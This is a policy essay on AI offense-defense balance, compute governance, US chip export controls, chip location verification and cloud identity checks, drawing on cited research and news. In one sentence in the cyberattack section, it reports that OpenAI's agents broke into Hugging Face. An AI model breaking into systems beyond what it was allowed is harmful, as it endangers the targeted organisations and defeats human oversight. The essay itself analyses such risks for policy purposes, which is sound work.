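The cost argument is weaker for software that many organisations share, because one search for flaws and one fix can protect all of them. It is stronger for a company with unusual systems. Withers thinks AI currently tends to help cyber defenders on balance. He says he gives the dangers more space because a reversal would be so serious, not because the evidence for one is better.

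### Cheaper computing and the leaders' advantage

The number of holders rises even if nobody publishes a model, because training gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The cost fell because chips provided more computing per dollar and better algorithms needed less computing.

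This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach over time, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so everyone improves, including those with the largest budgets. An individual may eventually be able to train a model with some dangerous ability, but the largest investors will have had such a model first and will usually have a better one by then.

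Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips doubled in computing power per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for the image test about every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of achieving the same result by a factor of roughly 3.6 each year. A training run that cost $100 million would cost $1 million a little over three and a half years later. Other kinds of model may improve faster or more slowly.

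The leaders can use their head start to protect others. They must discover that a capability is dangerous, build a defence and get it into use before a dangerous holder acquires the same capability:

discovery time + building time + deployment time < head start

If a developer needs one month to discover that its model can break into a common operating system, two months to prepare fixes with the manufacturer, and three months for customers to install them, it needs a six-month head start. If it has only four months, customers are exposed for two. For downloadable models, the head start is the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's appearance in the best closed model and in an open one. A leading developer that publishes its own weights has no head start unless it warns defenders first, as Z.AI did before publishing GLM-5.3.

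Even a long enough head start does not protect defenders if a better model does not provide a better defence. Lohn points out that a better model brings no benefit when a task is simple enough for a worse one to do equally well. The same is true when performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cite software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, leaving the leaders little room to stay ahead. If an attack needs only ceiling-level performance, the leaders' remaining advantage is that they can afford to run many more copies of a model than a small group can.

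The leaders must also be willing and able to help. Pilz and colleagues warn that companies may not build defences unprompted, so governments may have to pay for them. Some defences need legal permission. A system that protects people from AI-driven manipulation might have to read their private messages, and one that stops intrusions might need to act on a hospital's network without waiting for a human.

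A head start can also shrink if thieves steal a model's weights. It can grow through secrecy and spending, and leading companies have kept more of their algorithms secret and raised their spending quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021. Leaders don't develop every dangerous tool first, though. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing used for the language model GPT-3, so a specialised biological tool might first appear in a small laboratory.

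### Six factors that affect the balance

Training cost is only one influence on who can attack and how well others can defend. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) derived six factors, each with two parts, from known harmful and protective uses of AI. The last column below relates these factors to the holder model, which is not part of their paper.

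| Factor | Its two parts | Main effect in the holder model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | Range of tasks; skill at each | Raises p for attackers who lacked skill, and lowers s if defenders use it |
| Accessibility and control | Who may use the system and at what cost; how finely they can direct it | Sets n, and decides which defenders can take part |
| Adaptability | How easily users can modify it; how easily its knowledge transfers to another model | Raises p if users remove safeguards, and lowers s if defenders can retrain quickly |
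| Spread and release | The developer's control over distribution; how many devices and platforms can run it | Sets how fast n grows |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters; monitoring and audits | Lowers p |
| Social and political setting | International stability; strength of regulation | Changes attackers' motives, and how well prepared others are |

Corsi and colleagues apply the list to disinformation. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that convinces even professionals, but the same knowledge can help a detector catch subtle errors. Propagandists can retrain an open model to ignore its filters, and defenders can retrain one to recognise a new style of propaganda. If somebody compresses a large model into a version that runs on a phone, nobody can monitor its use through a central service.

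Access can limit a model's effects in this account, because even a capable and adaptable model does little harm or good if hardly anyone can use it. Corsi and colleagues present easy access only as a help to attackers in their disinformation example, but elsewhere they acknowledge that restricting access also holds back protective uses. They believe attackers often have an advantage in any case, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole society.

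The list shows what to look for, but readers cannot use it to determine whether a particular release is safe, because it has no measurements or weights, which Corsi and colleagues leave to future work. They also warn that a system can favour attack in one field and defence in another, so each use has to be assessed separately.

### Cyberattacks and biological attacks

Defences are much easier to distribute in cybersecurity than in biology. A software company can write a fix once and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost, while a vaccine manufacturer has to make and deliver a dose for every person. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by then the disease had spread worldwide.

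Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that biology favours the attacker because cures take time to develop, many viruses still have none, and a pathogen replicates while researchers work. Self-replication also means that a single successful attack may cause a catastrophic pandemic, so the most important figure in the holder model is the chance of at least one success. For ordinary cybercrime, the expected number of successes is a reasonable guide, because society can absorb many small losses.

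A better model may not help the defender much in biology. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a defender with a stronger model can look for the same flaws as an attacker with a weaker one and find them first.

Biological attackers need materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions. Pilz and colleagues recommend controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker even when the knowledge is freely available. These controls lower p without reducing the number of people who hold a model. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which despite limited expertise killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 with the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They argue that a similar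 group with AI could do far more damage. The case shows that some groups have the motive, but not how much a model would help them.

Software defence is also slower than the ease of copying suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "patch lag" in infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, where known flaws can remain unpatched for years or decades. Operators often cannot stop a system to update it, or they depend on old software whose maker has gone out of business. The Chrome browser is much easier to defend because it receives frequent updates. In the inequality above, deployment time may be days for a browser and years for a water plant, so a six-month head start would protect the browser but not the plant. Physical damage takes even longer to repair. A burnt-out transformer, for example, can take years to replace.

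AI could make cyberattacks more frequent and more likely to succeed. Sophisticated attacks have needed months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, which Withers gives as one reason for their limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If AI systems carried out every stage, from finding targets to causing damage, the number of attacks would no longer depend on the number of skilled people. Attacks would also be harder to detect, because defenders often find intruders by the messages that pass between malware and its operators, and an AI system working alone would need to send few or none. In September 2025, Withers saw only early signs of such abilities, but less than a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

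Defenders gain from the same speed. They can use AI to watch whole networks around the clock and respond before an intruder has finished. They can also share data on threats openly, which attackers who depend on secrecy often cannot do. But mistakes usually harm defenders more than attackers. A bank that automatically shuts down its payment system by mistake suffers a serious loss, while a criminal whose attack fails can usually try another bank.

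### Whether to restrict, defend or adapt

These differences lie behind four positions on how far dangerous capabilities should spread.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for non-proliferation. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defence, and limit it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They consider it debatable whether to limit a technology that favours attack but does only local harm. They judge that AI often favours attackers in biology and against critical infrastructure, so they want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, developers to protect model weights from theft, and AI services to detect and block malicious use. They aim to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states, not to create a single holder. In the model, this removes the holders with the highest p.

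The most serious objection is that a general-purpose AI model has many uses. The same model may help to secure a browser, where repairs are quick, and to attack a water plant, where they are slow. A rule that puts the whole model in one category must either let attackers use it against the water plant or stop defenders from using it to secure the browser. A developer can respond by restricting particular functions or users, but only while it controls the weights. Chip controls also become less effective over time, as the computing needed for a given capability falls (the access effect).

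In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and suggests that one of them may be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. In his best-known thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. The holder model shows why good intentions would not be enough. If a million people could each destroy a city, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one destroyed city that year would be 63 percent. Bostrom considers much stronger preventive policing and global governance as possible protections.

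The hypothesis is conditional, so it gives no evidence that AI is such a technology. Its remedy is also dangerous, because an authority able to watch and stop everybody would itself hold exceptional power. The argument is most persuasive when L is very large and no defence can bring s close to zero. It is a much weaker argument for restricting a tool whose worst misuse is fraud.

Buterin takes the opposite approach and argues for strengthening defences, which he calls defensive acceleration. In the model, he would lower s for everyone and accept a larger n. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, argues that research on international conflict contradicts this view. It says that technologies have no built-in tendency towards attack or defence, and that a defensive system can itself make war more likely. For instance, a state with an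 effective missile shield might feel free to strike first. The essay concludes that peace comes more from statecraft than from invention.

That objection applies best to rival states that deter each other. It is weaker for terrorists and criminals, because leaving a target vulnerable does not restrain them. Better ventilation in public buildings or faster repairs in hospitals would limit the harm these groups could do, and would not threaten another country. The essay partly exempts AI, and especially biotechnology, but says that defensive work in these fields still needs careful execution and attention to institutions. A more practical problem for Buterin is that s may stay high for organisations that cannot install new defences, and attackers will look for these organisations first.

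In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. They therefore recommend reducing the harm from a given level of spread by helping people avoid dangerous uses, defend against them and recover afterwards. Recovery lowers L, which the other three positions mostly neglect. For example, a hospital with good backups can restore its records after a successful attack.

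Adaptation works less well when the first attack does irreversible damage or spreads faster than institutions can react. Backups do not help against a pandemic, and a society cannot learn from a disaster that destroys its capacity to respond. Adaptation also takes time, which restricting access to a capability can provide. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to learn about dangerous capabilities from leading developers and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. For capabilities that heavily favour attack, they want governments to be ready to restrict access before the danger is obvious, because by then there may already be too many holders to control.

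## Chips: a concentrated supply chain and its use as a control point

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, before seeing what harm the models trained on them would do. These restrictions provide several years of evidence on restricting a capability early, and on how far a government can rely on a few companies to carry out its decision.

### From the lithography machine to the buyer

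Chipmaking starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The smallest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, buy these machines. The finished processor goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. Nvidia and other designers then sell the chips to cloud companies, AI developers and governments.

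Published market shares differ mainly because analysts define the markets differently. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) covers foundry revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, uses a broader market that includes companies manufacturing chips they design themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the oldest figures, which cover the narrower markets that matter most for AI.

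| Step | Leading firm | Share | What the share measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | 100% | EUV machines, about 2023 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Foundry | TSMC | About 90% | Advanced chips made for outside customers, 2020 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Foundry | TSMC | 70.4% | All foundry revenue, late 2025 | Evertiq |
| Foundry | TSMC | 44% | Broader manufacturing revenue, forecast for 2026 | Zeng |
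| Design | Nvidia | Over 90% | Graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres, 2021–2023 | Sastry and colleagues |

The 90 percent figure is the oldest, but it best describes the relevant foundry market because AI chips need advanced manufacturing. Even the lowest figure, 44 percent, makes the market highly concentrated by the American standard, because TSMC's share alone adds 44² = 1,936 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the threshold is 1,800. Samsung came second in late 2025 with 7.1 percent of foundry revenue. Nvidia's share covers only GPUs, so it excludes the AI chips that Google designs for itself. There are more buyers than suppliers, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that only tens of organisations develop frontier AI.

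Competitors cannot enter quickly because EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think manufacturers could make high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently.

### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control AI development more easily through compute than through data, algorithms or skilled staff, and give four reasons. Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can pass it on. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. It also comes from a concentrated supply chain, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies.

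Trained models are much harder to control in this way. Sastry and colleagues rate them low on detectability and quantifiability, because one copy runs on a small fraction of the compute that training took, and an inspector has little chance of finding the computer that runs it. They therefore want governments to regulate development as well as use.

In their account, control over compute lets a government see who can train large models, change who gets the means to do so, and stop those who break rules. They warn that such control can threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. They recommend that officials leave small-scale computing alone and regularly review which chips are controlled.

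### American export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and reinforced it in October 2023. The rule covered advanced chips and computers containing them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them, which is why the controls also cover manufacturing equipment.

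In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by tier of country, and controlled the export of some model weights. Industry and American allies protested. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026. The rule would have let the US government refuse chips to buyers in most of the world, and dropping it left the companies involved to decide on far more sales themselves.

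In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. In January 2026 BIS began to judge each application for such sales separately instead of presuming that it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

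Saif Khan, a former White House official, estimated that this limit would allow about two million chips, which he compared to the compute owned by a typical American frontier company (The News, *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*). The policy could therefore have created more holders of frontier-scale compute in China, but BIS kept the power to refuse any sale.

China's government also restricted imports of the H200 because it wanted technology companies to buy Chinese processors. By November 2026, according to Financial Express, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing, not Washington, to let them into the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without publicly explaining why.

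On 19 November 2026 BIS tightened its controls again. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer has an American parent company and the exporter reports the sale. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. The same rule covers large data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

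Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. During that time, no president could approve Blackwell sales to China as Trump approved H200 sales. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, requiring American officials to negotiate with allies first and then to impose the controls on foreign companies directly. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of showing their location.

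### Smuggling and checks on a chip's location

Export controls work only if chips stay with their approved buyers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that some chips indisputably reach China illegally, but that nobody knows exactly how many. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, has mapped several routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examined the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

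An importer's purchases set an upper limit on how many chips it could have diverted. If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, $4.6 billion would buy 115,000 chips, and the importer could have diverted any number from zero to that total. Seizures give a minimum, because they miss smugglers who weren't caught.

Suppliers also try to prevent diversion. Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*. One firm cutting off buyers can prevent more diversion than many customs inspections, though it may also shut out honest buyers.

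Location checks would let an authority follow chips after the sale. In the version that CSET considers most practical, a server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with its secret key. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply gets back to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler cannot make the reply arrive sooner, but anyone who extracted the key could reply from a computer in Singapore while the chip was elsewhere. Busy networks also cause late replies, so a late reply does not prove that the chip has moved and can only give inspectors a reason to visit.

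*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that this method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and that a software-only version looks feasible and fairly cheap. CSET is more cautious. It expects the method to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS chooses one, and having a certified third party run the servers. It also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after resale. That would improve enforcement by centralising information about the world's AI hardware.

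Critics doubt both the technology and its value. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since said that AI-focused cloud customers outside the United States must adopt software that can track its processors. This is strong evidence that tracking is possible, but it does not show that the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

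Location checks can catch physical smuggling of AI chips, but they cannot identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which may serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

The bill leaves much to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which gave the department up to a year to require a security mechanism. On-site audits could count as one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for periodic rather than surprise audits, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

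Other proposed functions would restrict how chips are used, as well as report where they are. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting the connections between chips so that buyers can't join many of them into one training system, disabling chips remotely, and preventing a risky training run unless several parties consent. The proposals vary in readiness, and some would need fundamental research first. A remote switch would centralise control the most and create a new way for many chips to fail at once, because anyone who stole the means to operate it could turn off the chips that hospitals and security companies rely on.

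### Who a chip limit delays

A chip limit applies to both attackers and defenders. If a Brazilian bank wants its own advanced chips to watch for intruders, its supplier must now obtain a licence. Scarcity can even cost defenders more than attackers. In the earlier example of a search for software flaws, if scarcity doubled the price of computing, the company with 10,000 systems would pay another $10 million and the attacker only another $50,000.

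The limit also does not affect models that have already been released. The hackers who used DeepSeek's model, for example, needed only enough hardware to run it, and they could keep using it under any new export rule. Export controls are better suited to delaying the next model in places that would have to train their own.

That delay shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If a capability costs C₀ operations today and developers need g times less compute for it each year, the cost after t years is:

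C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

The table applies this to a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ operations. Its last column can also be read as the delay for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | Time until the cost falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
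| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |

Published estimates span the table's whole range, partly because they measure different things. Pilz and colleagues report a halving time of nine months for an image test, which is equivalent to a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Withers's figure of at least ten times a year is for the fall in the price of a given capability. That price also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers compete, so the figure probably overstates the gain from better algorithms alone.

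The calculation assumes that the restricted developer learns new methods as soon as the leader does. The delay is longer if leading companies keep their methods secret, and shorter if the restricted developer acquires more chips, whether smuggled or made domestically. If efficiency triples each year, a developer that also doubles its stock of chips each year improves sixfold annually and reaches the leader's present capability in 1.3 years instead of 2.1. If anyone publishes the weights of a model with the same capability, the remaining delay disappears.

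Either delay would give defenders enough time to repair a browser, but too little to repair many water plants. A government could try to prolong the delay by lowering the compute limit. With a threefold annual gain, it would have to cut the limit to a ninth after two years to keep the same capability out of reach, and with a sixfold gain, to a thirty-sixth. The rule would then cover more universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, although Sastry and colleagues advise leaving small-scale computing alone. Some dangerous models may never need much compute, so a limit aimed at large language models would miss a biological tool the size of AlphaFold.

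### Exposure to a single failure

The concentrated supply chain that lets governments control chips also exposes chip users to the same disruptions. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes and which China claims as its territory. An earthquake, a blockade or the collapse of the company could stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips. Other manufacturers could not replace that supply quickly, because new factories and lithography machines take years to build.

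Chips already in data centres would continue to work, so companies with large stocks would keep their compute while newcomers would have to wait for new chips. Attackers who needed only an existing model would be barely affected, but defenders who planned to run AI across thousands of systems might have to postpone their plans.

Splitting production between countries would reduce the chance of losing the whole supply at once. Suppose a factory supplying the whole world has a 2 percent chance each year of a long shutdown. If two factories in different countries each supplied half, with the same independent risk, the average loss would still be 2 percent of supply, but the chance of losing everything would fall from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. A government that wanted to withhold chips would have less control, however, because it would need both countries to agree. The United States already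 depends on the Netherlands and Japan in this way to restrict chipmaking equipment, as the negotiations required by the Match Act show.

China can also exploit concentration elsewhere in the supply chain. After the November rule, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and warned of harm to global chip supply, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China has previously restricted sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that China suspended those restrictions until November 2027, but that a separate truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027.

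### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

Opponents say strict controls push China to build the industry that the United States wants to hold back. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has made significant progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. American officials apparently concluded that selling the H200, while withholding better chips, could slow this effort. Nvidia would profit from the sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that keeping American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors.

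Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, think that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, but found little sign that the sales change China's plan to supply itself with chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports support this view. If China wanted its own industry only because it could not buy American chips, it would have little reason to limit imports of them.

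This evidence does not settle what effect the original controls had. After three years of restrictions, Chinese officials had good reason to fear that Washington would cut off supplies again, and they might have made the same choice even if the controls had started the effort. A ban on chip sales gives Chinese manufacturers a guaranteed market, but a ban on advanced lithography machines makes it harder for them to supply that market. The argument that controls speed up self-supply is therefore strongest against a ban on chips alone, whereas the United States has restricted both chips and equipment.

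Output figures would help settle the dispute, but they are hard to establish. Analysts can estimate output by multiplying the number of wafers, the chips per wafer and the yield, which is the share of chips that work. With 10,000 wafers, 60 chips per wafer and a yield of 40 percent, a factory makes 240,000 working chips. At a yield of 20 percent, it makes 120,000. Manufacturers seldom publish their yields, so two careful analysts can differ by a factor of two.

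Revenue is easier to find but covers every kind of chip. SMIC, China's largest foundry, earned $2.49 billion in the last quarter of 2025, about 7 percent of TSMC's revenue. Evertiq links SMIC's growth that quarter to demand from China's effort to supply itself with chips. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC was catching up with Samsung, which was still in second place, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These figures don't show how many AI chips SMIC makes or how many it would have made without the controls.

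## Cloud providers, public computing and training spread over many sites

Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, but developers can also rent them. As the United States tightened its limits on sales to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the same chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to data centres in the region that served Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the chips but apparently could rent them. Whether a government can prevent such rentals depends on the companies that run the data centres.

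### What a cloud provider can see and stop

A cloud provider keeps the machine and bills by use, so it can measure and stop a customer's computing, which a chip maker cannot do after selling a chip. It usually cannot see what the customer is computing, because the customer brings its own code and data.

The meter still reveals a good deal. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the most a customer can compute is:

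maximum operations = chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × seconds

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, a plausible rate for training, it would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴. Without inspecting the customer's work, the provider can therefore rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but it cannot tell whether the customer trained a language model or simulated the weather.

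Once a cloud customer has finished training a model, it can copy the model to its own hardware. Closing the account after that takes away the customer's rented computing power but not the model.

A few companies have this power over a large part of the market. Gambacorta and Shreeti put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at nearly three-quarters in about 2024. If each had 25 percent, the three would add 1,875 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, just above the American threshold for high concentration. Synergy Research Group, which measures spending on cloud infrastructure, put Amazon at 29 percent, Microsoft at 20 and Google at 13 in the third quarter of 2025. Those shares add only 1,410 points, and most of the other firms are too small to add much. Neither estimate includes computing that companies such as xAI and Meta build for their own use.

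Individual sites are also very large. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes an earlier design that joins 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre and draws 10 gigawatts, or about 435 megawatts per site. Nobody can hide a site of that size from satellites or power grid operators.

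### An identity check from sign-up to refusal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for American companies that rent out basic computing, a business known as infrastructure as a service. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* gives the purpose as helping investigators obtain customer records and preventing foreigners from using American clouds for cyberattacks. Suppose that a foreign developer rents 10,000 H100s from an American provider through a reseller in Singapore. A scheme of this kind would work as follows:

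1. At sign-up, the reseller verifies who the developer is and who ultimately owns it. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024) explains that the duty would cover American providers and their foreign resellers alike.
2. The provider measures the developer's use and compares it with a threshold. An American order of 2023 used 10²⁶ operations for developers' own reports. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach that.
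3. The provider reports the developer to the government. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes the trigger as knowledge that a transaction could lead to a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge would count as having it.
4. The government decides whether to intervene. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the Secretary of Commerce could forbid or set conditions on service to customers from certain foreign jurisdictions. The provider would then close the account.

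Only the last step takes computing away from anyone. The first three give the government information that it could also use for other purposes, such as warning possible victims.

The think tank ITIF supported the proposal's aim but judged its measures ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). The proposal relied on two presidential orders, and it lost part of its legal basis when the one behind the AI reports lapsed in January 2025. The other order relies on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the president extended in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026).

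### American rules on rented computing in December 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 puts the first duty on the seller of the chips instead of the cloud provider. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies a large amount of computing power. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s.

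The seller must find out whom the data centre serves and who owns those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the law presumes the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt. The duty continues after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already in place can come under the rule when the operator changes how it uses them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a licence is also needed if a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing used only to recommend commercial products or content is exempt if the exporter reports it.

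The Bureau of Industry and Security also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing. The older and newer tests can give different results. A data centre that rents 900 of its 2,000 H100s (45 percent) to Chinese companies passes the older test but fails the new one, while a data centre that rents them 600 of its 1,000 chips fails the older test but passes the new one.

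The government's authority for the new rule is uncertain. BIS had previously advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers, which suggests it thought its existing powers were insufficient. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

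That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it has not become law. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. A weaker bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Neither is among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, but one of those three may cover the same ground. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips as well as their sale to China.

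If a court struck down the new rule, Nvidia would still have some control. The company has told buyers it will not supply those that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A private seller with over 90 percent of a market can enforce such a condition by refusing the next order, but it can also drop the condition without Congress's approval.

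### Where the checks fail

A restricted company can hide its ownership of a customer by holding it through a subsidiary in another country. The November rule therefore requires data centres to trace indirect ownership. Tracing does not help if an independent company rents the chips and passes on the finished model. The rule forbids that too, but to detect it, the provider would have to learn of an agreement between two of its customer's business partners.

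**Split workloads.** The limit of 758 H100s applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single unit. A company that rented 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators would have 3,500 without any operator passing the limit. If it used the five sites to train one model, they might count as linked, because the rule includes digital connections. But each operator would see only its own part, so somebody would have to compare all five sets of records to detect the link.

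Even without splitting, a customer just under the limit could run 757 H100s for a year. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly half of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. The limit restricts frontier training, but allows slower training of models that were at the frontier a few years ago.

The new rule covers chips under American export controls in foreign data centres, but not those installed in the United States, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore still rent computing in the United States. Requiring American providers to verify their customers' identities would help to close that gap. Neither measure covers foreign clouds that run on Chinese chips, and this second gap will grow if Chinese manufacturers improve.

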